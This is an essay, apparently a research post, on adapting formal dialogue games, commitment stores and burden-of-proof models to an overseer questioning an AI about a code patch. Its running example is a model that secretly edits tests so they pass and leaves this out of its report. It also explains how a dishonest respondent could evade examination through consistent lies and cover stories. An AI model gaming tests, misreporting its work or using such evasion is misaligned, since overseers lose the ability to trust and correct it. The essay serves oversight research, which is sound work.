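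The suspect made ten assertions about films directed by women, and then both agents closed the dialogue. Three of the ten arguments had no attackers, and each of the other seven conflicted with at least one other argument. A strict investigator accepts only labels that appear in every acceptable set of arguments, while a lenient one accepts labels that appear in at least one. Aler Tubella and colleagues contrast this with the usual statistical approach, which might count a system as compliant if it follows the rule in 90% of cases.

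The suspect is defined so that it cannot lie or withhold anything. It returns all the arguments related to the topic, and its labels correctly describe the recommender's output. Aler Tubella and colleagues take this assumption from their reading of information-seeking dialogue, in which the system "has the goal to provide all the information as requested". The assumption is reasonable when the auditor can run the recommender at will, since the suspect is then just the auditor's own software. But the framework does not apply to a suspect that chooses its replies.

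Something similar could still help with the patch. The overseer could give the model a few hundred other repair tasks and have a separate program record whether it changed any test files, so she would not need to take the model's word for it. She would learn how often the model edits tests in tasks like these, but not whether it did so this time. If she let the model write the descriptions itself, she would again have to assume that it reports truthfully.

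### Calling a system to account

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose that software agents should be able to give accounts of their own conduct and demand them from others. They adopt three phases of accountability from research on human institutions. First, the respondent gives an account of what it did. Next, the questioner asks for more information and the respondent justifies its conduct. Finally, the questioner reaches a judgment and may impose a sanction or a remedy. In the second phase, the questioner can ask "why" questions and also "what if" questions about how things would have gone if the respondent had known something else or followed different rules. This phase can combine inquiry, information-seeking and persuasion. Cranefield and Oren present the protocol for this phase as an open research challenge.

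They illustrate the idea with a fictional earthquake. A robot delivers supplies hours late, the condition of the wounded worsens, and the human operator asks the robot to explain the delay. The robot had avoided the direct route because another robot was carrying out a rescue there, and it met an unmapped obstacle on the longer route. The operator asks why it did not request a special mapping flight. It replies that its rules allow one only if the mission has high priority and the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour. Every robot in the story answers fully and truthfully, so the questioning works much like debugging.

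Two parts of the proposal would help an overseer with a less forthcoming respondent. The agent must keep records of its decisions before anyone asks for them, and the questioner can impose sanctions. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. The agent seems just as likely to put effort into its account of them. Their literature survey distinguishes accounts that an auditor checks against clear standards from narrative accounts, which one scholar calls "legitimating tales". The model's report on its patch is a narrative account.

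Cranefield and Oren's process starts when someone detects a failure or a poor result. The questioner then decides whether an inquiry is worthwhile, which it may not be if, say, a taxi is a minute late. In the patch case, all the tests pass, so the overseer has no failure to detect.

### The rules of examination

Socratic teachers, cross-examining barristers and political interviewers often know the subject already. They ask questions to find out what position the other person holds, or to show that it is inconsistent. *Discovering Inconsistency through Examination Dialogues* (Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon, 2005) named this type of dialogue and gave it formal rules. Walton's *Examination dialogue* (2006) used it as a framework for questioning expert opinion, which is close to what an overseer does when the model knows more than she does.

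The game takes place on a map of arguments and attacks that both parties know. Each argument promotes a value, such as liberty or security, and each party has its own ranking of the values. An attack succeeds for a party unless that party ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Two reasonable people can therefore accept different arguments from the same map.

The questioner has four moves:

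- ASK(*p*) requests the respondent's view of argument *p*. The respondent replies ACCEPT(*p*), DENY(*p*) or NO-COMMENT(*p*). The questioner may ask about each argument only once.
- FOUND(*p*, *status*) claims that the questioner knows the respondent's view of *p*, although the respondent declined to comment on it.
- RESOLVE(*S*) claims that the respondent's definite replies about the arguments in the set *S* cannot all be correct.
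- CONCEDE admits that the questioner can do neither.

Each of the last three types of move ends the game. The questioner wins by playing FOUND or RESOLVE, which she may do only if she can justify the claim. If she concedes, the respondent wins. With *n* arguments on the map, the game lasts at most 2*n* + 1 moves, enough for a question and a reply about each argument, plus one closing move.

Dunne and colleagues give an example in which argument *x* attacks *y*, *y* attacks *z*, and *z* attacks *x*. Arguments *x* and *z* promote value *A*, and *y* promotes value *B*.

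| Respondent's ranking | *x* attacks *y* | *y* attacks *z* | *z* attacks *x* | Arguments it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* above *B* | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | *y* and *z* |
| *B* above *A* | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | *x* and *y* |

If the respondent prefers *A*, the attack on *z* fails, so *z* stands and defeats *x*, leaving *y* undefeated. If it prefers *B*, the attack on *y* fails, so *y* stands and defeats *z*, leaving *x* undefeated. Anyone who ranks one value above the other must therefore accept *y* and exactly one of *x* and *z*.

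A respondent that denies *y* loses to RESOLVE({*y*}), and one that declines to comment on *y* loses to FOUND(*y*, ACCEPT). If it accepts *y*, it can still lose over the other two arguments. Accepting both *x* and *z*, or denying both, is inconsistent. If it comments on only one of them, the questioner can deduce its view of the other. Of the 27 possible combinations of replies to the three questions, 24 lose. In the other three, the respondent accepts *y* and either accepts one of *x* and *z* and denies the other, or declines to comment on both.

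Two of the surviving combinations are complete answers, one true and the other a lie. The questioner has to concede to both because the map is consistent with either. So an honest respondent that answers every question also "wins", and the overseer cannot tell from the result which respondent she was questioning.

The questioner can win the game and still have a false belief about what the respondent thinks of *x*. Suppose the respondent prefers *B*, and so really accepts *x* and rejects *z*. It accepts *y*, declines to comment on *x* and falsely accepts *z*. The questioner can then justify FOUND(*x*, DENY) from the map and the replies and win, even though the respondent really accepts *x*.

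### How hard is it to hide a position?

A respondent with something to hide must decide which questions to answer truthfully, which to answer falsely and which to decline. Declining all of them loses in the ring, and so does lying about all of them, because both strategies give the wrong response to *y*. Dunne and colleagues show that the decision can be computationally hard, since determining whether NO-COMMENT(*p*) loses is coNP-complete for the respondent.

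The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short proof that is quick to check. Here, "no" means that declining is safe. In the simplest case, where the respondent has not yet answered anything else, the proof is two rankings of the values, one under which *p* stands and one under which it falls. Showing that declining loses requires ruling out every such pair, and ten values have 3,628,800 rankings. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class. Unless P equals NP, no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the map.

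This gives an overseer little protection against a capable respondent. The result concerns the worst case, and a map with three values has only six rankings, which a computer can check immediately. The overseer faces the same difficulty, because she is not allowed to play FOUND until she can justify it. If the respondent is better at the calculation than she is, the difficulty helps the respondent.

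A respondent that is willing to lie can avoid the hard problem. It chooses a false ranking and answers every question as someone with that ranking would. It never declines to comment, so the questioner cannot play FOUND, and its replies are consistent, so she cannot play RESOLVE. The respondent can calculate its answers quickly if every cycle of attacks on the map includes arguments that promote different values. Under a single ranking, an attack survives only if the attacker's value ranks at least as high as the target's, so a cycle can survive only if all its arguments promote the same value. With no cycles left, the respondent can start from the unattacked arguments and work through the rest in order.

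The only replies the questioner can force from such a respondent are those that are the same under every ranking. In the ring, that means she can force it to accept *y*, which she could have worked out from the map alone.

Dunne and colleagues ask how much it would help the questioner to limit the number of "no comment" or false replies. She can enforce a limit on "no comment" by counting, but to enforce a limit on false replies she would have to recognise them. They also expect that a questioner with a limited number of questions would have to choose each one based on the earlier replies. To help her choose, they translate the map into a logical formula, with a variable for each argument, showing whether the respondent accepts it, and a variable for each ordered pair of values, showing whether the respondent prefers the first to the second. She then looks for questions whose answers either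 make the formula unsatisfiable, which exposes an inconsistency, or leave only one possible position.

### Questions that force a commitment

Asking whether the respondent accepts *y* reveals nothing about its values, because everyone accepts *y*. Asking why it accepts *y* is more informative. In *Asking the Right Question*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2008) look for questions that the respondent cannot evade and cannot answer without revealing an underlying principle.

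The example has seven arguments, and three of them, A5, A6 and A7, form a ring like the one above, with A5 in the position of *y*, A6 of *x* and A7 of *z*. The interviewee can answer the question "How is A5 defended?" in two ways. It can say that A7 defeats A6, but this works only if A7 survives the attack from A5, so the interviewee has to rank the value of A6 and A7 above that of A5. Or it can say that the attack from A6 fails, which requires the opposite ranking.

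Some arguments that everyone accepts are not worth asking about in this way. In the same example, everyone also accepts A2 and A4, but the interviewee could defend these without appealing to any ranking, and so without revealing one. Bench-Capon and colleagues call a set of arguments uncontested if everyone accepts all its members and the set is admissible when every attack succeeds. The questioner should challenge the arguments that everyone accepts but that fall outside the largest uncontested set. In this example, the only one is A5. On a large map, though, the questioner now has to do the hard calculation. Checking whether a given set is uncontested is coNP-complete, and deciding whether an argument belongs to the largest such set is coNP-hard.

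A respondent that answers from a false ranking will be able to answer this question too. Asking it is still useful to the overseer, because a stated principle covers many cases. If the respondent claims to put thoroughness above speed, she can compare that claim with its behavior on the next task.

### The shared map

Dunne and colleagues' rules of examination assume that both parties know and understand the same complete map of facts and arguments, such as the subject matter in a classroom, legislation in a political interview, or evidence and testimony in a trial. In an oral examination, the examiner usually knows this material better than the candidate does, whereas an overseer who questions a capable AI system usually knows less than the system.

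An incomplete map can let lies through, and it can also lead the questioner to accuse an honest respondent of inconsistency. Suppose the respondent knows of a fourth argument, *w*, which attacks *y*, promotes *B* and has no attackers. The attack succeeds under both rankings because *w* and *y* promote the same value. With *y* defeated, *z* stands and defeats *x*, so an honest respondent accepts *z* and *w* and denies *x* and *y*. But the questioner's map does not contain *w*. When the respondent truthfully denies *y*, she plays RESOLVE({*y*}), which her map justifies, and accuses it of an inconsistency, so it would have been safer for the respondent to lie and accept *y*.

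The overseer could ask the model to supply the missing arguments, but a model that left the edited tests out of its report to hide them would leave them off the map too. Examination is more promising where she can draw the map herself. For example, a company's written rules for releasing software might be short enough for her to list every argument for and against an exception. She could then examine the model on when it thinks an exception is justified, although this would still test only whether its position is coherent.

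For a question of fact, such as whether the tests are the original ones, the overseer needs information from outside the conversation. Cogan and colleagues describe a "verification" dialogue, in which a questioner who already believes something asks whether the other party believes it too, to check that he has his facts right. The overseer could use the same short exchange to check the model's honesty instead. If she has already compared the test files with the originals and found the changes, she can ask the model whether it edited them and see whether it admits it.

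## What does a record of commitments do, and can it be kept for a language model?

If the model denies that it edited the tests, the overseer will want to hold it to that answer. In a dialogue game, she does this through the model's commitment store, the record of what it has committed to. How much the store helps her depends on the rules for updating it, and some well-known rules add commitments to her own store as easily as to the model's.

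### The rules of Hamblin's game and of DC

In the main game of Hamblin's *Fallacies*, a statement enters the speaker's commitment store. It also enters the hearer's, unless the hearer denies it or declares no commitment to it in the next move. If the hearer asks "why" instead, the statement stays out of her store until she accepts the reasons, openly or tacitly. Asking "why" also commits the other party to the challenged statement, unless that party disowns it. A question that offers alternatives commits the asker to at least one of them being true, so an overseer who asks "Did you change the parser or the lexer?" has accepted that the model changed at least one. Saying "no commitment" removes a statement from the speaker's store. A party whose store contains both a statement and its negation must give up one of them if the other party demands it. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction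 in Critical Discussion*, criticizes the game for letting both players retract forever.

Jim Mackenzie designed the game DC in 1979 to study the fallacy of begging the question. David Moore later amended its rules for a tutoring system. The table gives the amended rules, following Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003), *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*.

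| Speaker's move | Speaker's store | Hearer's store |
|---|---|---|
| States *P* | Gains *P* | Gains *P* |
| States *P* in answer to "Why *Q*?" | Gains *P* and "if *P* then *Q*" | Gains *P* and "if *P* then *Q*" |
| Asks whether *P* | No change | No change |
| Challenges *P* ("Why *P*?") | Loses *P*, gains a record of the challenge | Gains *P* |
| Withdraws *P* | Loses *P* | No change |
| Demands that the hearer resolve a conflict | No change | No change until the hearer replies |

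A party may demand resolution when the hearer's store contains an immediate contradiction, or when the hearer has withdrawn or challenged something that follows immediately from her other commitments. The hearer must then withdraw one of the statements involved or affirm the disputed consequence. Only short inferences count as immediate. In Prakken's example, *p*, *p → q* and *q → r* immediately imply *q* but not *r*.

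### When silence counts as consent

In DC, an unchallenged statement commits the hearer as well as the speaker. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998), which describes a descendant of DC, justifies this rule on the grounds that people mostly believe what others say. That fairly describes colleagues chatting, but the rule can harm an overseer by committing them to any statement from the AI system that they don't challenge.

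Suppose the model states *correct*. She challenges it, which removes *correct* from her store, and the model answers *pass*. The rule for answers to challenges then adds *pass* and *pass → correct* to her store, although she has said nothing about either. If she challenges *correct* again, the model can demand that she resolve the conflict, because *correct* follows immediately from her commitments. She must then accept the patch or find the statement she wants to withdraw.

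She can get out of an unwanted commitment by challenging the statement. Prakken describes this as the hearer's only way out, but the version that Yuan and colleagues give also allows her to withdraw the commitment. Either way, she gets one move per turn, so she can't disown a statement and ask a question in the same turn. A challenge also removes only one statement from her store, and it invites an answer that adds two. The problem is worse with real reports, which present all their claims at once. If a model's report makes fifty claims and she objects to three, this rule treats her as agreeing to the other forty-seven.

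The rule for challenges can also add statements to the model's record that the model never made. If the questioner asks "Why is it supposed that the tests were edited?", the claim that the tests were edited enters the model's commitment store and looks like an admission until the model withdraws it.

Yuan and colleagues tested DC by building two programs, Simon and Chris, that debated capital punishment by choosing randomly among the moves open to them. A referee program enforced the rules. In four transcripts the programs made 258 legal moves, 19 of which were fallacious on the researchers' reading. The referee intervened 35 times, 24 of them inappropriately. In one exchange, Simon says that capital punishment is acceptable, Chris says that it is not, and Simon demands that Chris resolve the contradiction in Chris's commitment store. Chris had made only one of the two statements, and the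 other was in its store because Simon had made it.

Their revised game, DE, splits each store into a list of assertions and a list of concessions. A statement goes on the speaker's assertion list and the hearer's concession list, and asserting something removes its negation from the speaker's own concessions. A party may challenge only what the other has asserted. The researchers then ran the programs under the new rules and found no inappropriate challenges in three transcripts containing 146 legal moves. But all three demands for resolution still misrepresented one of the parties. When Simon asserts a view, Chris asserts the opposite and Simon doesn't object, Simon counts as inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues suggest allowing such demands only against assertions.

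An overseer can go further and exempt herself from the hearer's half of the rule, so her store gains only what she expressly concedes. The two parties need not follow the same rules, and symmetry matters less in a patch review than in a debating exercise for students.

### Permissive and rigorous games

Walton and Krabbe also distinguish assertions from concessions. A party must defend what it asserts if asked, but it need not defend what it merely concedes, which the other side may still use in argument. If the overseer concedes *pass* for the sake of argument, the model cannot then ask her to prove it.

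In their permissive game, as Prakken describes it, a party cannot stay silent and must reply in each turn to every challenge and argument in the other party's last turn. A party who receives an argument must concede or challenge each premise, including the unstated premise that the stated ones support the conclusion. The overseer therefore cannot become committed to a claim by overlooking it, though replying to a fifty-claim report would take her a long time. After a retraction, the party's remaining commitments must also no longer imply the retracted statement.

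The permissive game and DC both make it hard to ask a respondent the same thing twice. The permissive game forbids a party to ask about a statement to which the other is already committed. DC allows the question but forbids anyone to make a statement that is in both stores. When one of the programs in the DC test was asked whether capital punishment was acceptable, the referee rejected either answer, since "yes" and "no" were in both stores, and the program finally had to say that it was not sure. These rules are meant to prevent pointless repetition, but repeating a question is one of the simplest ways to test a respondent, and an overseer should keep that option. DE restores it by allowing a party to repeat a statement in answer to a question or a challenge.

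The rigorous game is for settling what already follows from a party's position, and the only retraction it allows is one that ends the game. Krabbe explains how it fits inside the permissive game. Suppose the model has conceded that it edited three test files, and that tests edited by a patch's author are no evidence for the patch. It still will not concede that these test results are no evidence. The overseer may demand a rigorous dialogue on that point. If she wins, the model must concede the point, and can retract that concession later only by also retracting one of the earlier concessions she used to win.

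### What a retraction should cost

A respondent must sometimes retract commitments, or nobody could correct it, but if it retracts them at will, nobody can hold it to anything. Krabbe proposes that the consequences of retracting a commitment depend on its type.

| Commitment | Must the party defend it? | May the party retract it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Yes | Yes | The party loses the dispute |
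| Reason given for a claim | Yes | Yes, except in fully rigorous dialogue | The rest of that argument goes too |
| Free concession | No | Yes, in permissive dialogue | No justification is due, but other retractions may follow |
| Presumption | No | Yes | The party must justify the retraction |
| Axiom or principle | No | No | Retracting it abandons the dialogue |

An example explains the second row. Peter claims that the fine skating weather will hold, because John told him that the almanac predicts it. Olga doubts the almanac, so Peter drops it and cites weather reports instead. If Olga then asks whether John is reliable, her question no longer bears on Peter's claim. Krabbe therefore suggests that a party who withdraws a premise also withdraws any reasons given for it and the premises that worked together with it. He adds, after a comment by Chris Reed, that this applies only where the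 premises depend on one another, so the party keeps any independent reasons for the same claim.

Krabbe's rule keeps a debate tidy, but it could remove statements from the record that the overseer still needs. Suppose the model argues that the patch is correct because all the tests pass and the tests cover the fault. She questions the coverage, and the model withdraws that premise and cites a code review instead. Under the rule, the model is no longer committed to the claim that all the tests pass either, so if she keeps asking about the tests, she is questioning a claim it no longer has to defend. A respondent could use this to escape an awkward statement by withdrawing another premise of the same argument. The overseer should keep a record of withdrawn statements, with the time and circumstances of each withdrawal, even if they no longer count as current commitments.

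Krabbe also holds that a party who withdraws an assertion owes no explanation, because it is giving in to its opponent. That makes sense when the opponent only wants to win, but the overseer wants to know why the model withdrew the assertion. The model may have rerun the original tests and found a failure, or it may have just learned that she has seen the edited files. The withdrawal looks the same in both cases, and the model's explanation is her best chance of telling them apart.

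A model should therefore be able to retract an honest error with almost no penalty, especially if it volunteers the retraction before anyone has acted on the claim. Penalizing it would teach it to defend its mistakes. The case for attaching conditions to a retraction is strongest when someone has already relied on the statement. In Krabbe's example, a speaker admits that a man is trustworthy, waits for the conclusion that the man's statement should be accepted, and then doubts his trustworthiness after all. If the overseer has approved a release because the model said the tests passed, a late retraction should at least require the model to give a reason and the overseer to reopen every decision that relied on the claim.

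The rules for commitments should also depend on the purpose of the conversation. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, describes inquiry as cumulative, meaning that the parties build only on what they have established so that they will not have to retract it later. Brainstorming about possible causes of a bug needs much looser rules. An overseer should therefore tell the model whether she is conducting an inquiry or brainstorming.

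### Hidden commitments

Hamblin's game has no remedy for a player who answers "no commitment" to everything. Walton tried to fix this by dividing the commitment store into a light side, which contains what a party has openly accepted, and a dark side, which contains commitments that others can only guess at and the party itself may not know about. If a player says "no commitment" to a statement on its dark side, the statement moves immediately to the light side. The other player can then use it as a premise, and the evasive player may be unable to retract it. Krabbe likewise suggests that a hidden commitment, once revealed, should stay fixed for the rest of the dialogue.

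In the patch game, the model answered the question about the original tests with "no commitment". If *edited* were on its dark side, this evasive answer would put *edited* on the record. But somebody has to know what is on the dark side. In a formal model, the designer writes it down. Prakken leaves dark-side commitments out of his worked example because they are hard to model computationally, and observes that they deprive the game of a public semantics.

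Walton suggests inferring a speaker's commitments from conduct. He imagines a reporter who condemns politicians for accepting paid trips and large speaking fees but has accepted the same benefits herself. Her words and actions do not logically contradict each other, but they point to incompatible commitments. Similarly, if a model's answer states that nobody should alter tests to make a patch pass, but its change history shows that it altered three, the overseer has grounds to ask for an explanation. She needs the change history to make this comparison, so the rule helps her use evidence she already has but does not uncover anything new.

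Inferred commitments can also be disputed. In another of Walton's examples, critics accused the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, of abandoning conservatism by proposing a much larger national health-care system. Its defenders replied that there was such a thing as progressive conservatism. An overseer who infers a model's commitments from its developer's published rules should expect a similar reply, such as that the user's instructions permitted an exception, and sometimes that reply will be true.

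### What the record can catch

A commitment store makes contradictions easier to find, but following the dialogue rules does not by itself reveal them. *Dialethic Dialogue* states that a store need not be consistent, and that an inconsistency becomes an issue only when another participant notices it and demands a resolution. Software could detect contradictions, which would help in a long technical exchange.

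The order of questions matters too. In Prakken's example of cross-examination, a witness says the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor first gets the witness to agree that he is a student and that the day fell in the summer holiday, and only then asks, "Aren't all students away during the summer?" By then the witness has committed himself to the facts that make his story doubtful. Similarly, the overseer could ask the model which files it opened, and in what order, before she mentions the tests.

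Shifting definitions are harder to catch. If the model says "the test suite passes" and later explains that it meant the suite as it now stands, the stored sentence has not changed and nothing contradicts it. The questioner can catch the shift only if the definition is stored too. Yet a respondent must be free to narrow a claim that it first put too broadly. *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000), a framework for scientific debate about whether chemicals cause cancer, includes a move that lets a speaker restate an argument with an added condition. Both versions stay in the history, so a reader can see that the claim has become weaker.

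The commitment store does nothing against omission, and it exposes consistent lies no better than an examination dialogue does. A careful liar's store may even be more consistent than an honest respondent's, since an honest respondent misremembers things and corrects itself. An overseer who treats consistency as a sign of honesty will therefore do worst against the most careful liar.

### From prose to propositions

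All these games assume that the parties speak in numbered propositions. A language model writes paragraphs, so somebody must turn "The parser fix is in and everything is green, with only minor cleanup elsewhere" into a list of commitments. They must decide whether "everything" includes the tests that the model skipped, and whether editing a test is "minor cleanup". The wording they choose determines what the model can later be said to have contradicted.

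The overseer could have another language model do this job and also test whether one statement follows from another or conflicts with it. Mistakes in either task would produce false contradictions like those Simon and Chris ran into, where a party had to answer for something it never said. A simple precaution is to show the respondent the extracted list and ask it to confirm or correct each item before the questioning continues. After confirming the list, the respondent can no longer excuse a contradiction by saying that the extractor misread a vague sentence.

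To record a hedged answer, the commitment store needs more than a yes or a no. In *Risk Agoras*, every claim has a label for its degree of support, and one suggested scale runs from "certain" through "confirmed", "probable", "plausible" and "supported" down to "open". A participant may revise a label later. Anyone who contests a claim must, if asked, offer a different label or assert the opposite more strongly. If the store records these labels, a change from "certain" to "plausible" shows up as a partial retraction, even though the wording of the claim stays the same.

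But the labels leave some loopholes. The framework distinguishes proposing a claim from asserting it, and its rule against contradicting oneself covers only assertions, so a model that only proposes claims would never break it. The framework also lets speakers give a conclusion any label, regardless of the premises' labels, so an argument can go from "open" premises to a "certain" conclusion. An overseer could close this second loophole by refusing to let a conclusion carry a stronger label than the weakest premise the argument needs.

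### New sessions and other copies

A person is still bound today by an answer they gave yesterday, but it is not obvious who is bound by a language model's answer. A new session normally starts without the old transcript, and the same model may answer the same question differently because its output is partly random. A contradiction between two sessions is therefore weaker evidence of lying than a contradiction within one.

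The overseer could carry the store between sessions as text. At the start of a new session, the overseer would give the model the list from the last one and ask it to affirm or retract each item, with reasons. The model would be responsible for its answers from then on, but it would not have observed the earlier session, so its affirmation that the tests were untouched may rest only on the list. For important decisions, it seems better to attach the commitments to the deployed system and the organisation responsible for it than to any one conversation.

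Copies also let the overseer find out what a system would have answered earlier in a dialogue, which she cannot do with a person. In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. A dishonest debater can use an ambiguous term, wait for its opponent to attack, and then choose whichever meaning escapes the attack. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe a form of cross-examination in which the opponent may question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. Because that copy has not seen the later argument, it cannot choose a definition to suit it.

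In the patch example, the overseer would save the state of the conversation just after the model says that the test suite passes. After she finds the edited files, she could return to the saved state and ask a copy of the model, "Does 'the test suite' mean the files as they were before you started?" If the copy says yes, the claim is false by the model's own definition. If it says no, the model can keep its definition, but she has a reason to ask what changed.

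The method works against a respondent that makes up its meanings as it goes along, but not against one that settled on a cover story before making the claim, because its copies will all give the same story without communicating. The questioner also has to spot the ambiguous term. In a debate, the questioner is another AI system, which may well be able to do this. An overseer working alone has to do it herself, though she can put the question to several copies and see whether they agree.

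### Experiments on follow-up questions

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model cross-examine another about a factual claim and then judge whether the claim was true. The method relies on a false claim being likely to conflict with other things the model says. It was meant to catch mistakes, where the model isn't trying to keep its answers consistent with a lie. In the same year, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues tried to detect deliberate lies in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. After a suspected lie, they asked a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and gave the answers to a simple statistical classifier. The classifier was trained on a model that had been told to lie, but it also worked on some other models and other kinds of lie. It looked for a pattern in the answers, so none of them had to contradict the lie. Both studies used an early generation of models.

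A bigger problem for a commitment store is how easily models retract their answers. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks and then challenged each answer with a phrase such as the one in the title. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17% on average between the first answer and the last. A contradiction obtained this way shows that the model gives way under pressure, but it is little evidence of whether the model is honest.

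*SycEval* (2025), by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, counted good and bad retractions separately. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions in mathematics and medicine and then rebutted the answers. The models retracted their answers in about 58% of cases. In about 44% of all cases they moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in about 15% from a right answer to a wrong one. Corrections were more common partly because the rebuttals to wrong answers argued for the right ones. Even so, penalizing every retraction equally would have discouraged more corrections than new errors.

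Models can also rely on an earlier commitment for too long. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Across six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces. The models tended to make assumptions and offer full solutions too early, then rely on those solutions after new information had arrived. An overseer might make this worse by reading back an early answer and asking the model to stand by it. It would be better to ask the model which of its earlier statements the new information affects.

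Newer models may well behave differently, and none of these experiments tested a capable model that had a reason to keep its answers consistent. The experiments do support asking for specific statements that can be checked, rather than asking "Are you sure?", which can lead honest and dishonest respondents alike to retract. A question such as "Which files did you compare, and what did you find?" adds statements to the commitment store that the overseer can check against the files.

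## Who has to prove what, and what follows from silence?

If the overseer asks which files the model compared and it does not answer, its commitment store does not change, but she still has to accept or reject the patch. Courts must also reach a verdict when a point remains unproved, so they decide in advance which party loses in that case. That party has the burden of proof, and the standard of proof determines how strongly it must support the point. A review with a fixed number of questions can use the same rule once they have all been asked.

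### Three burdens

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for several different duties. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, separate three of them, and in *Burdens of proof and presumptions* (2018) they reduce each one to a question:

- Burden of production: who loses on a point if nobody provides any evidence for it?
- Burden of persuasion: who loses on a point in the end if the evidence is balanced?
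- Tactical burden: who would probably lose if the present stage were the last one?

The law assigns the burdens of production and persuasion, and neither moves to the other party. Slight evidence is enough to meet the burden of production, which then no longer matters in the case. The burden of persuasion matters only at the end, when the decision-maker applies the full standard of proof. Nobody assigns the tactical burden, which falls on whichever party is currently losing and so can shift between them many times.

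The burdens of production and persuasion can fall on different parties even for a single point. In a murder trial, the prosecution must prove the killing and the intent. The accused must produce some evidence of self-defence before the court will consider that defence, but he does not have to prove it. Once he has produced the evidence, the prosecution must prove that he did not act in self-defence.

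A patch review could follow the same pattern. The model would be in the prosecution's position, because it made the claim and is seeking a decision in its favour. It would have both the burden of producing evidence that the patch is *correct* and the burden of persuading the overseer. The overseer would have to produce some evidence of an exception, such as edited tests, and the model would then have to persuade her that the exception does not apply.

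| Stage | Who would lose if the review ended here? |
|---|---|
| 1. The model claims *correct* without support | The model |
| 2. The model supplies a log of passing tests | The overseer |
| 3. The overseer finds that three test files changed during the session | The model |
| 4. The model produces a log in which a formatting tool changed only the spacing | The overseer |
| 5. The overseer runs the original tests, and two fail | The model |

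The model met its burden of production at stage 2, and the overseer met hers at stage 3. The tactical burden shifted between them four times, while the burden of persuasion stayed on the model throughout. Prakken and Sartor explain that the party with the burden of persuasion has to remove doubt, while the other party only has to raise it, so the tactical burden is heavier for the model.

None of these burdens requires the model to reveal that it edited the tests. At stage 2 it is winning, so it has no tactical reason to add anything. If the overseer never looks at the file dates, she will accept the patch. Civil courts handle this problem separately, with disclosure rules that require parties to hand over relevant documents.

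### How Carneades assigns the burdens

Carneades is a formal model of argument, and also a computer program, named after a Greek sceptic. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, designed it so that someone can assign the burden separately for each premise of an argument. They do this by giving every premise one of three types:

- An ordinary premise needs support from the party who gave the argument, even if nobody has questioned it.
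- An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and then it needs support too.
- An exception blocks the argument if somebody supports it well enough. Merely asking about it has no effect.

If the decision-maker has already accepted or rejected a statement, that decision overrides these rules.

In the argument "*pass*, so *correct*", *pass* is an ordinary premise, which the model supports with its log. The designer of the review must also decide how to treat the question of whether the tests are the originals.

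| Treatment | If the overseer says nothing | If she asks but has no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *original* is an ordinary premise | The argument fails until the model supports *original* | The same |
| *original* is an assumption | The argument stands | The argument fails until the model supports *original* |
| *edited* is an exception | The argument stands | The argument stands |

Only the ordinary premise protects an overseer who has no particular reason to ask about the tests. But the designer can't make everything an ordinary premise, because there is no limit to what could be wrong with a patch.

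Gordon and colleagues suggest giving the burden to the party with better access to the evidence. They also observe that it is easier to show that a source has been unreliable once than to show that it never has. So when they model arguments from expert opinion, they treat the expert's unreliability as an exception, which the critic must support. These two considerations conflict in the patch case. The model knows better than the overseer what it did to the tests, but "I edited no tests" is a negative claim. The model should still have to prove it, because this negative is easy to prove. The project has a limited number of test files, and a program can compare each one with the original. "The patch has no hidden defects" is much harder to prove, since no list of checks would cover every possibility.

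Argumentation theorists disagree about whether a critical question should shift the burden of proof by itself or only when the questioner supports it with evidence. Carneades lets a designer choose for each question. An overseer who knows less than the model has good reason to want questions that need no supporting evidence, but a questioner who can demand proof without supplying evidence can also keep an honest respondent busy indefinitely.

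Exceptions cause a further difficulty when the evidence is balanced. Suppose the overseer has shown that the test files changed, the model has offered an innocent explanation, and the two arguments are equally strong. If a claim succeeds only when its argument is stronger, *edited* fails, so the exception does not apply and the patch passes, even though the model was supposed to have the burden of persuasion. Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, avoid this by replacing the exception with an ordinary premise once someone has produced evidence for it, so that the model must then prove *original*.

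Prakken and Sartor, in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, object that this makes the party with the burden argue positively for the premise. In a trial, the prosecution should also be able to succeed by discrediting the evidence of self-defence. The equivalent in the patch case would be the model showing that the file dates are unreliable. But the overseer still wouldn't know whether the tests were the original ones, so for her the restriction seems more an advantage than a fault.

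### Standards of proof

In Gordon and Walton's model, an audience, such as a jury or an overseer, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. An argument counts only if no exception applies and each premise either is accepted by the audience or meets its own standard of proof. Let *s* be the weight of the strongest such argument for the claim and *o* the weight of the strongest one against it, or 0 if there is none. The stricter standards also use a minimum weight *α*, a required margin *β* and a cap on opposition *γ*.

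Suppose the test log gives *correct* a support of *s* = 0.8, and the changed file dates give it an opposition of *o* = 0.3. The overseer has set *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3 and *γ* = 0.2.

| Standard | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument for the claim counts | Met |
| Preponderance of evidence | *s* > *o* | Met, since 0.8 > 0.3 |
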